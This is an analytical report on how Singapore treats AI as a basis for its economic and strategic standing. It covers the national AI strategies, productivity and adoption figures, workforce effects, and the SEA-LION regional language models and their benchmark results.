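# Singapore's view of AI as a basis for a small state's economic and strategic standing

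## Why does Singapore tie its standing to AI?

Singapore is a city-state at the tip of the Malay Peninsula that has been independent since 1965. It had 6.11 million people in June 2025, only 3.66 million of them citizens, according to the government's *Population in Brief 2025* (2025). A year later it had 1.98 million non-residents, about two-thirds of them foreign workers (*Overall Population*, 2026). Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong told Parliament that the fertility rate had fallen to 0.87 from 1.24 a decade earlier (Bernama, *Singapore Fertility Rate Drops to New Low in 2025*, 2026). At that rate, 100 residents would have 44 children and 19 grandchildren.

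Singapore has almost no natural resources and depends on trade, much of it in other countries' goods passing through. In his *National Day Rally 2026* speech on 23 August, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the country handles so many re-exports and transhipments that officials cannot trace the supply chain behind every product. Since February 2026, Wong has also chaired the ministerial council that directs Singapore's AI policy. A foreign-policy belief much older than AI helps explain why a prime minister would take on that job.

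### Living by being useful

Lee Kuan Yew, the founding prime minister, set out the belief in a 2009 lecture on foreign policy, *MM Lee Kuan Yew at the S. Rajaratnam Lecture 2009*. He argued that a small country needs as many friends as it can get and also the freedom to be itself. It wins friends, he said, by giving other countries an interest in its survival rather than by being liked. Ministers call this relevance, meaning that Singapore is useful enough to other countries and companies that they want it to succeed.

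Lee said that small countries "perform no vital or irreplaceable functions in the international system", so he thought Singapore had to keep finding ways to be useful to stay relevant. Otherwise, he said, a developed country would have no particular reason to look at Singapore when it could invest in larger neighbours with more land, labour and natural resources.

His best example was China, which was once hostile to Singapore but came to find it useful. In the 1960s and 1970s Chinese media berated Singapore as a lackey of the American imperialists. Then Deng Xiaoping visited in 1978 and saw how far China had fallen behind. In 1985 Goh Keng Swee, a retired deputy prime minister of Singapore, became an adviser to China's State Council on developing the coastal areas. Between 1996 and 2009 Singapore trained more than 16,000 Chinese officials.

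In *Why Small Countries Should Not Behave Like A Small Country*, the retired diplomat Bilahari Kausikan says that relevance is an artefact that people have to make and maintain, and that it is always relevance to somebody about something. What makes Singapore matter to one country may not matter to another, or to the same country a year later.

If usefulness wears out like this, each new technology threatens a country's existing usefulness and gives it a chance to become useful in a new way. Wong made this connection at the rally. He said Singapore had got through industrialisation, then computers, then the internet by mastering each technology, attracting the leading companies and retraining its people, and that AI was the next such technology.

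### The strategies of 2019 and 2023

The government first made AI part of the argument in 2019. Breakthroughs in computer vision, neural networks and language processing had prompted officials to draw up a plan, according to *AI in the Public Service* (2025) in the civil service journal Ethos. Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, conceded in the foreword to Smart Nation Singapore's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that a small country lacks large markets and a large research base. He thought Singapore could compensate by building up AI research and getting government, companies and researchers to work together.

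According to Singapore's AI strategy, the technology is often ready before the processes, systems and regulations around it, which are slow to redesign. A compact state whose agencies coordinate well might do that work faster than a big one. The planners accepted that larger economies would keep their lead in some fields, and that Singapore would have to choose where to build its own capabilities and where to use advances made elsewhere.

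They began with five National AI Projects:

- planning freight movements, for instance by pooling trucking jobs so that lorries earn revenue in both directions
- making municipal services more responsive and reliable
- predicting and managing chronic disease
- adapting teaching and assessment to each pupil
- clearing travellers across the border faster and more securely

Five "enablers", or general conditions for using AI, supported the projects: talent, data, a trusted environment, international collaboration, and partnership between researchers, industry and government. A new National AI Office was to set the agenda. *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Unveiled*, from what is now the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), dates the office to 1 October 2019. The stated aim was to lead in developing and deploying AI in key sectors by 2030. But four of the five projects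 concerned public services at home, and only freight planning directly involved the trade that makes Singapore useful to others.

Singapore released its second strategy, NAIS 2.0, in December 2023, after generative AI had arrived. The government's summary on the OECD's policy database, *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025), lists three shifts: from seeing AI as an opportunity to seeing it as a necessity, from local to global ambitions, and from flagship projects to whole systems. Singapore made these changes partly because AI had become more powerful, more accessible and more worrying. It also faced more competition, since a few companies and countries held most of the talent and resources, and other small countries were moving quickly to attract the rest.

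The summary explains "necessity" as a need for both experts and ordinary users to know AI. The text of the strategy, archived in AGORA's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023), makes a stronger case, arguing that Singapore's economy relies on knowledge work and so is especially exposed to AI whether or not the government acts. On this reasoning, inaction is also a risk, because firms that do not lead the change may face disruption at a time they did not choose.

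Singapore expanded the five enablers to ten, in three groups. The first group drives activity and consists of industry, government and research. The second concerns people and consists of talent, capabilities and "placemaking" (giving the AI community somewhere to meet). The third covers infrastructure and environment. It consists of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs), data, a trusted environment, and being a "leader in thought and action", which is the diplomatic enabler. Singapore based fifteen actions on these enablers, to be carried out over three to five years.

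Wong, then deputy prime minister, called Singapore a "tiny little island" when he launched the strategy. In *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy*, Wong (2023) said that the country could not compete head-on in size or fiscal resources, or match the major powers in raw computing power, and that every leading city in the world wanted to be an AI hub. He hoped Singapore could still earn a place among the pace-setters by being a reliable and trusted partner. Simon Chesterman, who directs AI governance at AI Singapore, the national AI programme, said in comments carried by EDB, the state's investment-promotion agency, that Singapore needed to be "a port for ideas".

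### The council, the Budget speech and the 2026 update

In 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong took charge himself. He set out the core of Singapore's view in his Budget speech of 12 February, in the chapter *Harness AI As A Strategic Advantage*. Wong said AI can help the country overcome its structural constraints of limited natural resources, a rapidly ageing population and a tight labour market. He said Singapore's advantage lies in deploying AI effectively, responsibly and at speed, and "does not lie in building the largest frontier models", the most capable general AI models of the day, which mostly come from American and Chinese companies at very high cost. He offered companies and researchers a trusted hub where they could develop, test and deploy AI faster and more coherently than in many larger countries.

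The argument depends heavily on that last comparison, but Wong's evidence for it was weak. He pointed to more than 60 firms, including Google and Microsoft, that had set up AI centres in Singapore. This shows that companies want to be there, but not that anyone in Singapore deploys AI faster than people elsewhere.

Wong also used the speech to create the National AI Council. He chairs it, and its members include Gan and the health minister, Ong Ye Kung (Mothership, 2026). In 2019 the government had given the job of setting the agenda to an office inside its digital agency. Wong said he made the change because pilots and isolated experiments were no longer enough. The council will oversee AI Missions in four sectors, and he wanted the agencies that fund research, write regulations and attract investors to work toward the same goals. If the main obstacle is coordination, as the 2019 planners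 thought, having the prime minister chair the council is a sensible response.

Other ministers have also favoured deploying AI over building models. *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore* (2026) credits Gan with the view that Singapore is unlikely to be at the frontier of model development but can be at the frontier of deployment at scale. The committees reviewing the country's economic strategy took the same position in June and added that Singapore should not compete on the largest data centres either, according to Xinhua's *Singapore targets global leadership in AI solutions* (2026).

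The plainest reason is that Singapore has too little money to compete on spending. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, told a meeting of AI safety researchers on 18 May 2026 that the country "will not, and cannot, try to outspend the world's biggest spenders". In that address, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), she proposed competing on trust instead. A company choosing where to put a research centre, or a government choosing a partner, should care whether the surroundings are stable and well governed, so she counts safety as part of what Singapore offers them and not as a brake on innovation. She said only that a trusted AI ecosystem "may ultimately" attract more than a merely fast one.

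Two days later she announced the update to NAIS 2.0. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026* she admitted that Singapore's domestic market may not warrant much attention on its own, but said that its global connections and record of trusted adoption make it compelling. Lee made nearly the same point about larger neighbours in 2009.

Teo called the update a "double-click" rather than a reboot. It keeps the ten enablers, renames placemaking "ecosystem integration", and gives each enabler a refreshed priority, which MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) summarises. The main change since 2023 was in how the benefits were spread. Most businesses were still experimenting, and the Government of Singapore warned in the full text of "K-shaped outcomes", in which a few firms, workers and countries pull away from the rest. Teo later gave a further reason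 in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at IBM Think on Tour Singapore* (2026). People had used personal computers and email at work before using them at home, but with AI, individuals were ahead of their employers. So the emphasis moved to helping organisations catch up. In the foreword, she also listed sovereignty among the hard questions facing governments. None of the ten priorities is about sovereignty, though the one on compute comes close, since it mentions that future supply is uncertain.

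Wong returned to AI at the National Day Rally in August and based nearly all of his argument on trust. He said Singapore's place in supply chains, business and finance depends on trust, which is getting harder to find elsewhere. He also promised to embrace technology "on our own terms". Judging by his examples, those terms are conditions on how technology is used inside Singapore. Driverless vehicles will expand no faster than the state can retrain drivers, social media platforms must check children's ages properly, and people must stay in control of AI agents. His examples did not cover who owns or supplies the technology. Limiting the pace of adoption is also in some tension with the Budget speech, where speed was part of Singapore's advantage. *S'pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI* (Devaraj, 2026) reported that in October Wong was still talking about adopting AI at a pace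 that spreads its benefits broadly. A government that slows adoption to protect workers may well be right, but it gives up some of its lead over larger countries.

### Three claims that travel together

Ministers usually present this as a single argument, but it contains at least three claims, each of which could be true even if the others are false.

One reason is that AI makes up for a shortage of workers. Wong told a press club dialogue in June that AI could be a "game changer" for cities short of labour (Devaraj, 2026, *AI can be 'game changer' in cities like S'pore*). Even if he is right, Singapore could get this benefit entirely from imported software, as any ageing city could, and that would give nobody abroad a new reason to care about Singapore.

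Another reason is that AI makes Singapore useful and influential abroad. Teo told Parliament in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026* that the country is "frequently at the table" and that its approach to AI makes it a credible partner. This influence does not require productivity gains at home. A country can host negotiations, run tests and publish open language models for its region while its small firms work much as they did before.

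The third claim is that being useful protects Singapore's freedom of action. Balakrishnan gave the foreign-policy version in February 2026 (MFA Singapore, *Speeches by MFA Political Office Holders during the Committee Of Supply Debate*, 2026). He rejected sheltering under one dominant power, because that would make Singapore a vassal state, and said that it wants to be "useful, but not made use of". The port and the banks might provide this protection even if AI came to nothing. Usefulness can also attract pressure. At the rally, Wong described American complaints that Chinese goods were reaching the United States through Southeast Asia to avoid tariffs. Singapore is open to that complaint because it is a transhipment hub, which is also a large part of why it is useful.

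The phrase "offsetting size" is similarly ambiguous. It can refer to income per head, in which case a small population is not in itself a handicap, since a country of six million can be as rich per person as one of 300 million. If AI lets each worker produce more, Singaporeans can become richer regardless of their country's rank.

Standing can also mean total weight, which is how large the economy is relative to others and how much its government can bring to a negotiation. If AI doubled output per head in two equally productive countries, one of 6 million people and one of 60 million, the larger economy would still be ten times the size of the smaller. To gain weight, Singapore has to get more out of AI than larger countries do, and keep doing so after they have copied what worked.

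Standing can also mean autonomy, the ability to refuse a larger power and withstand the consequences. If hospitals, banks and port terminals come to run on a model from one foreign company, the country may be richer but also easier to threaten. Teo raised this problem in her speech to the safety researchers, listing over-dependence as the last of four concerns, after trust, cybersecurity and jobs. She said countries may come to rely on systems they don't control and can't fully inspect, without knowing how access to them is decided.

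## Can using AI widely make up for a small workforce and market?

An economy grows by adding workers or by producing more per worker, and Singapore has few workers left to add. The Economic Strategy Review, published in June 2026 to reset the country's economic plans, put labour force participation at around 70%, which would rank among the highest rates in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Resident unemployment is near 3%, which economists generally count as full employment. The country is already drawing on people of retirement age, with employment rising fastest among those aged 65 and over.

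Foreigners are the remaining source of workers, and the government decides how many to admit. The shortage that AI is meant to offset is therefore partly a result of policy. The committees want Singapore to keep admitting specialists in fields such as AI while gradually relying less on low-cost, low-skilled labour.

The argument is that Singapore's workforce barely grows, so extra output has to come from each worker, and AI raises output per worker. The planners argued in 2019 that a compact state can coordinate its regulators, firms and researchers faster than a large one. On this view, AI gets into ordinary use earlier, and companies then come to Singapore to develop and test their products, bringing business that a home market of six million people could not support.

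The claim about compactness is the least obvious of these, and a project for container lorries is the best argument for it. Singapore's hauliers get stuck in congestion because each firm dispatches its lorries without seeing conditions across the whole system. No single firm can fix this, however good its software. Enterprise Singapore, the agency that supports local companies, is pooling data from across the industry, including live traffic, so that AI can plan for the entire network. A country with dozens of ports and several layers of government would find that harder to arrange. But the project is still in development, so there are no results yet to support the claim.

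### The arithmetic of growth

Economic growth is roughly growth in the workforce plus growth in output per worker. The trade ministry expects the economy to grow 2–3% a year over the next decade. For growth to stay in that range, output per worker would have to rise 1.5–2.5% a year if the workforce grew 0.5% a year, for example, or 2.5–3.5% a year if the workforce shrank 0.5% a year.

Singapore's productivity has recently grown at about that rate. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Productivity TFP on wage growth for workers* (2026) puts productivity growth from 2020 to 2025 at 3.0% a year per worker, or 2.6% per hour worked. The period starts in the pandemic slump, which makes the growth look stronger. Even so, for the growth target to hold, AI only has to help keep productivity rising at roughly its recent pace while the workforce contributes less and less.

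Hitting the target would make Singaporeans richer, but Singapore's economy would grow relative to larger ones only if they gained less from AI. For example, a small economy of 100 growing 2% a year would reach 122 after ten years, or 134 if AI added a percentage point to its annual growth. An economy that started at 1,000 with the same 2% growth would still be ten times as big if AI added a full point there too. If AI added only half a point, the larger economy would end up about 9.5 times as big, so getting twice as much out of AI for a decade would cut the ratio by roughly a twentieth.

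Even that small gain depends on Singapore keeping its lead, and other countries can copy its approach. The Economic Strategy Review lists national AI plans in the United States, China, Britain, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, and a ministerial council and a grant scheme are not hard to imitate. If AI's benefit is mostly a one-off improvement that every country gets eventually, an early adopter loses its lead in output once the others catch up. It may still keep what arrived in the meantime, such as laboratories, suppliers and engineers. The committees seem to recognise this. They write of a "narrow window of opportunity" and want to tie investors so closely to local research institutes and suppliers that the investors will stay when costs rise.

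Some evidence suggests that attracting leading companies helps other firms. The trade ministry estimated that a 10% increase in exposure to firms backed by EDB, the investment-promotion agency, raised value added at other firms by 8.3% and value added per worker by 6.2%. However, that study covers EDB-backed firms in general, and an AI laboratory may have a smaller effect than a chip plant. For example, AMI Labs, the start-up founded by Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, expects its Singapore office to grow to around 20 people over the next year.

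### The Missions and the subsidies

The AI Missions are the government's most ambitious instrument. Officials and companies in four sectors are to write problem statements sharp enough that leading AI companies will come to Singapore to solve them. Government of Singapore puts the four sectors at around 40% of GDP in 2025, which is a measure of how big the sectors are and says nothing about how much AI adds to them. The aims differ by sector:

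- **Advanced manufacturing:** faster product development and better-run production lines and supply chains
- **Financial services:** catching financial crime, helping people manage money, and new kinds of cross-border payment
- **Connectivity:** handling denser air traffic and busier port terminals as space and workers run short
- **Healthcare:** supporting diagnosis and clinical decisions, and using staff and equipment more efficiently

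This choice of sectors partly makes up for the small market. The port handles over 30 million twenty-foot container units a year and Changi Airport around 70 million passenger movements, so a company can test its software there at the scale of a much larger country. Singapore's factories and banks also serve customers far beyond the island. Healthcare is the exception, since most patients are residents. There the government offers long-running health records and an integrated public system, and hopes that health systems elsewhere will adopt the tools that work.

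Two further schemes are meant to spread AI through the rest of the economy. Champions of AI gives selected leading companies expert advice, leadership training and help with retraining staff, so they can rebuild their whole operations around AI and serve as models for their industries. The National AI Impact Programme will support 10,000 small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) over three years, partly through grants for pre-approved software. It will also train 100,000 workers to use AI in their professions, starting with law and accounting.

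Most of the scarce labour that AI is meant to stretch is in SMEs. According to the Economic Strategy Review, they employ 70% of the workforce but produce only 47% of value added. That works out at about S$124,000 per worker, against S$326,000 in larger firms. The programme's 10,000 firms are under 3% of the country's roughly 358,000 enterprises. Most of those are tiny, so a fairer comparison is with the 78,000 or so that have revenue between S$1 million and S$100 million. The programme would reach about one in eight of them.

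It is also hard to tell how much the subsidies raise national output. One of the committees' success stories is Yong Kang, a chain of traditional Chinese medicine clinics that used a 50% grant to adopt an AI tool for answering customers. Response times fell to under five minutes and bookings rose 20%. If the new patients would otherwise have gone to other clinics, the extra bookings added little to national output.

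The civil service offers more direct evidence of saved labour. The Singapore government reports that the Land Transport Authority cut the time for reporting on a computer system's vulnerabilities from two weeks to one day, and that the planning authority halved the time needed to draft tender conditions for land sales. These are the agencies' own figures for single tasks, but they measure how much work gets done in an hour, which most of the figures on private firms do not.

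### What the adoption figures measure

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the sector, tracks how many firms use AI. *Non-technology sector accounts for more than two-thirds of digital growth* (Roy Choudhury) gives its figures for SMEs in 2023 and 2024, and *Amid worries of a bubble, Singapore grows AI adoption* (Siew, 2025) gives those for larger firms. *Singapore's digital economy grows to 112 bln USD in 2025* (Xinhua, 2026) has the newest figures, for 2025.

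| Share of firms using AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMEs | 4.2% | 14.5% | 23.4% |
| Larger firms | 44.0% | 62.5% | 70.4% |

AI adoption among SMEs rose more than fivefold in two years from a very low base, but the gap between small and large firms widened from 40 percentage points to 47. IMDA's *Singapore Digital Economy Report 2025* (2025) found that 95.1% of SMEs already used at least one kind of digital tool in 2024, so a general dislike of technology does not seem to be the obstacle.

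The bigger problem is that a firm counts as an adopter if it uses AI in any way, so a shop that writes its adverts with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its compliance department. Other surveys give very different numbers. Sopri (2026), in *Adoption is not capability*, cites a study commissioned by Amazon's cloud business in which three-quarters of SMEs in financial services said they used AI. Sopri objects that in many firms the whole capability depends on one person, and is presumably lost when that person leaves.

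AI use is much more common among workers than among firms. Some 86% of workers told IMDA that they used AI at work in 2026, up from 78% a year earlier, whereas only 23.5% of all firms used it in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore's digital economy grows by $7.6b in 2025* (2026). The surveys are a year apart, and firms that use AI tend to employ more people, but the gap is still wide. Many people are probably using AI for their own tasks in firms that have not reorganised anything around it. Workers most often named productivity as a benefit, at 73%, but this was their own belief rather than a measure of their output.

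This fits the government's admission that most businesses are still experimenting and that few have seen returns across the whole enterprise. However, the government cites McKinsey's *State of AI in 2025* for this, not a survey of Singaporean firms. The closest thing to local evidence on returns is an IMDA study described by Chakraborty (2026) in *Use of sector-specific road maps linked to higher revenue*. It found that smaller firms that adopted the tools in the government's digital plans for their industries earned 12.2% more revenue, and that adoption could raise local workers' wages by 3%. But the plans cover digital tools in general, and revenue is a poor measure of output per worker.

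International comparisons don't settle much either. CNA's *Singapore leading Southeast Asia in AI use and adoption* (2026) covers a report by Google, the state investor Temasek and the consultancy Bain. The report put the share of Singapore's working population using AI at about seven in ten, and the intensity of use at nearly six times the regional average. Most of Singapore's neighbours are much poorer, so it ought to be ahead of them. The government's argument depends on how Singapore compares with places like the Emirates and South Korea, which also have AI ambitions. Singapore came third in Tortoise Media's 2025 Global AI Index, but the index combines investment, innovation and implementation, so a high rank can come from good research as well as wide use.

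Ministers also cite the number of AI Centres of Excellence, the company teams that build and test AI for their employers' own products and operations. Over 70 companies now have one in Singapore. The centre at Grab, the ride-hailing company, has built assistants that advise merchants and drivers on its platform. A separate centre for the manufacturing sector has supported close to 30 firms. One of them, Sunningdale, makes precision plastic parts and expects an AI system for spotting defects to save more than S$150,000 a year on each product. That estimate is more useful than a count of centres, but it is still a forecast from early trials.

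### Selling to the boom

Singapore's economy has benefited greatly from AI in 2026, mostly by supplying the companies that build it. In May the trade ministry forecast growth of 2–4% for the year. In August it raised the forecast to 4.5–5.5%, which MTI (2026) attributed to a stronger global AI investment boom than expected. In November it raised the forecast again, to around 6% (Oh, 2026). Third-quarter growth was 6.1%, led by wholesale trade, manufacturing and finance. AI-related demand lifted machinery trading, electronics and precision engineering, as companies around the world built data centres faster than the ministry had foreseen.

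The Singapore government's *Economic Survey of Singapore Second Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth that quarter at 5.9% (since revised to 6.4%) and attributed 3.6 percentage points of it to wholesale trade and manufacturing. Only part of that contribution was related to AI, but Singapore would have earned that part even if none of its clinics or law firms had used AI chatbots.

Output per hour worked in Singapore rose 3.7% in the first quarter and 3.9% in the second, according to the government's *Main Indicators of the Singapore Economy* (2026), well above the 2.6% average of the previous five years. Using AI may have contributed, but a boom in orders can produce such a rise by itself. A chip plant that runs closer to capacity produces more per hour with much the same staff, and the national average rises as high-value industries become a larger part of the economy. Isolating the effect of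 AI would require comparing similar firms that do and don't use it.

These figures also show that Singapore still grows partly by adding labour. If output rose 5.9% in the second quarter and output per hour rose 3.9%, then hours worked rose by about 2%, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth. That increase is four times the workforce growth assumed in the illustration above.

The ministry expects growth to fall to 2.5–4.5% in 2027 as the pace of new AI investment eases. The source of Singapore's growth therefore matters, because electronics orders can disappear when data-centre builders slow down, while a port or hospital that has learned to do more with the same staff keeps that gain.

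### Fewer jobs from the same growth

The Economic Strategy Review states that a given amount of growth will create fewer jobs than it used to. AI may save labour in different occupations from those short of workers, which would limit how much this helps Singapore. About 60% of employed residents are professionals, managers, executives or technicians, and much of their work is done on a computer, where AI is strongest. The committees expect steadier demand in early childhood education, allied health, social services and skilled trades such as electrical work, whose workforce is ageing. If an accounting firm needs fewer accountants, that won't ease the shortage of electricians unless some accountants retrain, quite possibly for lower pay. The committees acknowledge that many of these essential jobs are undervalued and underpaid.

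So the committees mainly want to help people move to new jobs. They propose "career bridges" from threatened occupations to safer ones that use similar skills, along with apprenticeships and better pay in care and the trades. Companies must currently report layoffs within five working days of telling staff, and the committees want the state to be told sooner, ideally while people are still in their jobs. They would widen income support for professionals, who often earn too much to qualify and take longer to find new work. Firms that take public money to adopt AI would have to redesign jobs and train people, and the government would review the support if workers saw no benefit. If the disruption is severe, the committees want structural changes so that the gains don't go only to owners of capital, but they don't specify those changes. Wong also promised in October to spread AI's benefits.

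The committees offer little evidence for their optimism. They write that "international studies" suggest AI can create and improve jobs rather than replace labour at scale, given the right interventions, but they cite only one piece. The trade ministry's study of EDB-backed firms found large gains in value added at other companies, but a rise of only 1.5% in local employment. However, resident unemployment was just 2.9% in June 2026, and employment grew by 14,000 in the second quarter. These figures are reassuring, but they are weak evidence of how AI affects jobs because they come from a year of 6% growth.

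The committees say that Singapore should not hold back AI to preserve existing jobs, because that would make its firms less competitive and eventually hurt workers. That is hard to reconcile with Wong's promise at the rally to introduce driverless vehicles only as fast as workers can be retrained. If he applied the same rule to accountants and bank clerks, AI would spread through offices only as fast as retraining courses could take people in.

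## Do SEA-LION and AI Verify give Singapore influence abroad?

Singapore offers other countries open language models for Southeast Asia, tools for testing AI systems, and a meeting place for people who disagree about AI. It gives the models and tools away, so the return has to come as influence.

If a Thai clinic runs a Singaporean model, Singapore has been useful to the clinic, but it has influence only if the clinic, its suppliers or its regulator then do something differently because of Singapore. Anyone can copy a free tool and keep it, so Singapore can't threaten to take it away. Any influence has to come from goodwill, example, or people getting used to Singapore's way of doing things.

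### Why the region wanted its own models

Southeast Asia has nearly 700 million people who speak more than a thousand languages, but AI companies train their models mostly on English and, in China, Chinese. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *SEA-LION* that popular open models did acceptably on benchmarks derived from English but worse on ones made for the region. Many open models did not support Filipino, Lao, Burmese or Khmer.

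Part of the trouble is how models process text. A model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using a list its developer fixes before training. If the list suits English, the model splits Lao into tiny fragments, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) measured this for several models and found that GPT-5 needed almost seven times as many tokens for Lao as for English, and Gemini 3 Pro 2.3 times as many. It also found that models confused related languages. "Lawas" means "week" in Ilocano and "body" in Cebuano, both spoken in the Philippines, and some models that got Ilocano maths problems wrong had started reasoning about health.

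There was also a political motive for SEA-LION. In 2024 Darius Liu, a team leader on the project, asked, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" He told Chandler (2024), in *Singapore's AI ambitions*, that speakers of Thai, Malay, Tamil or Tagalog would be left out. At the time, his team had 25 researchers in a small university office.

SEA-LION and MERaLiON, a speech model, are part of the same S$70 million national programme. A*STAR, a public research agency, developed MERaLiON to handle local accents, dialects and emotional cues, working with 17 companies, agencies and other users. Its uses include elderly care and protection against scam calls.

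### From scratch to borrowed bases

AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023, with three and seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It also designed its own tokenizer, which splits text into units called tokens. According to Computer Weekly, its vocabulary had 256,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for Meta's Llama 2.

Since then the team has adapted foreign open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. It usually trains these models further on regional text, then on examples of questions and good answers. For some versions, it skips the regional text.

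| SEA-LION version | Released | Base models | Who made the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2023 | None | AI Singapore |
| 2 | 2024 | Llama 3 | Meta (US) |
| 3 | 2024 | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | Meta, Google (US) |
| 3.5 | 2025 | Version 3's Llama models | Meta (US) |
| 4 | 2025–26 | Gemma 3, Qwen3, Apertus | Google (US), Alibaba (China), Swiss AI initiative |
| 4.5 | May 2026 | Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 | Alibaba (China), Google (US) |
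| 4.8 | September 2026 | Nemotron 3 | Nvidia (US) |

Cost is the obvious reason for building on other companies' models. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, and the Singaporean version added 100 billion, or about 0.3%, by the figures in TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The additional training for SEA-LION version 3 took six days for the Llama-based model and ten for the Gemma-based model, on eight servers rented from Amazon.

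SEA-LION stopped using Llama after version 3.5, but version 4 came in Google and Swiss variants as well as the Qwen one released in November 2025, and version 4.8 returned to an American base model. As TechNode's headline suggests, the press took the Qwen release as a switch from American to Chinese models. *Alibaba powers AI Singapore's latest large language model* (Fan, 2025), published in China's state-run China Daily, called it a "significant expansion" of Chinese open models on the global stage.

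The choices of base model look mostly technical. Ng and colleagues picked Gemma 2 for version 3 because it scored best on multilingual tests, and Qwen3 already covered 119 languages and dialects. In an interview with Thian for *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, Mark Pereira, AI Singapore's head of partnerships, called the approach a "multi-architectural strategy".

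SEA-LION relies on foreign models for its training as well as its base. Gemma and Qwen models generated about five million of the regional-language questions and answers used to train version 3. The Qwen model in version 4.5 was trained to imitate a much larger Qwen model, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*. Version 4.8 used an Nvidia model as its teacher.

### Is SEA-LION better than what it is built on?

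AI Singapore measures progress with SEA-HELM, a benchmark it developed with a Stanford researcher. The benchmark has five parts: standard language tasks, chat and instruction-following, regional linguistics, culture, and safety (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, *SEA-HELM*, 2025). Native speakers help build the tests. The benchmark began with Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, and now also includes Malay and Burmese.

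The extra training improves scores on SEA-HELM. Version 3 raised Llama 3.1's average from 41.5 to 61.8 and Gemma 2's from 55.3 to 69.4. The larger model in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) scored 63.4, compared with 49.3 for its Nvidia base. The gains were large in languages where the base was weak (Tamil went from 22 to 56, Burmese from 5 to 31) and small where it was already good (Indonesian went from 71 to 73).

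However, AI Singapore built both the models and the benchmark, and it compared version 4.8 only with Nvidia's models. Its developers also admit that they included no Filipino text in the further training and that they kept Nvidia's tokenizer, which needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the earlier SEA-LION one.

Han and colleagues offer an outside comparison, with less flattering results. They had professional translators put standard tests into Southeast Asian languages, then ran SEA-LION version 4, its base and several commercial models. These are the scores for the eight languages with the least training data, which include Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Javanese:

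| Test | Gemini 3.7 Flash | SEA-LION v4 (27B) | Gemma 3 (27B), its base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, % correct | 96.4 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| Science, % correct | 86.1 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Answering questions on a passage | 81.7 | 74.4 | 73.9 |
| Summarising | 36.2 | 28.8 | 29.7 |
| Translating (lower is better) | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

SEA-LION scores level with its base model and well below Gemini, even though the Gemma version had further training, which *OpenSeal* (2026) puts at about 500 billion tokens. The comparison has limits. Most of the team behind it work at Google, which makes both Gemini and Gemma. Translated school maths can't show whether a model understands local manners or slang, which is what SEA-LION is for. Versions 4.5 and 4.8 of SEA-LION might do better.

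Still, the result fits a wider pattern. In Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), models specialised in Arabic trailed general multilingual ones, possibly because they were older. A specialist team starts from a base model that is already months old, while the large companies keep improving their own coverage of smaller languages. SEA-LION may be hardest to displace where people can't or don't want to use a commercial service. The version 4 models can run on a laptop, and an Indonesian team won a prize for a small offline server that brings AI to schools without internet access.

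### Who uses it

By May 2026, SEA-LION had over 60 deployments across the region in healthcare, education, finance and the public sector, according to the Government of Singapore. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how many people use each deployment. Pereira's best example was a system that helped migrant workers in Thailand with legal disputes. It sounds very much like Talking Justice, a UN Women project. Talking Justice was still a proof of concept when AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* described it after a summit in November 2025. Several other users named there are Singaporean, such as the women's group AWARE and the National Institute of Education.

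Downloads are modest as well. The most popular model in AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had about 2,900 downloads in a month. This figure understates use, because one download can serve many users and some people access the models through cloud services instead.

GoTo, the Indonesian company behind the ride-hailing app Gojek, is the most important case. It built its Sahabat-AI model on SEA-LION, which was built on Google's Gemma 2, and uses the model in Gojek to understand Indonesian better. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* reports that 38 million monthly users of GoTo's payment app have access to the company's AI assistant, Dira, though some may not use it.

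GoTo, a large foreign company, chose Singapore's work as a starting point, but it now has its own engineers and its own name on the product. In October 2026 it released an Indonesian-language model that is free for commercial use and supports four regional languages, according to *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public* (Yeo, 2026). Indonesian developers can now start from an Indonesian company's model, which is a success for the region but gives them less reason to come to Singapore.

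### Independence, influence or skills?

Nobody abroad can switch off a model that people have downloaded and run on their own machines, so SEA-LION is a partial answer to Liu's question. But anyone who downloads Gemma or Qwen directly gets the same protection. Foreign companies could still stop releasing new base models. If they all did, AI Singapore would have to keep adapting ageing models or go back to training from scratch, at far greater cost. Using base models from several companies makes it less likely that one firm's decision would leave the project without a new model to build on.

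The benchmark and the data are better evidence of influence. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025) states directly under its headline that the model tops SEA-HELM, the Singapore benchmark. A company that wants that ranking has to get better at what Singapore chose to measure.

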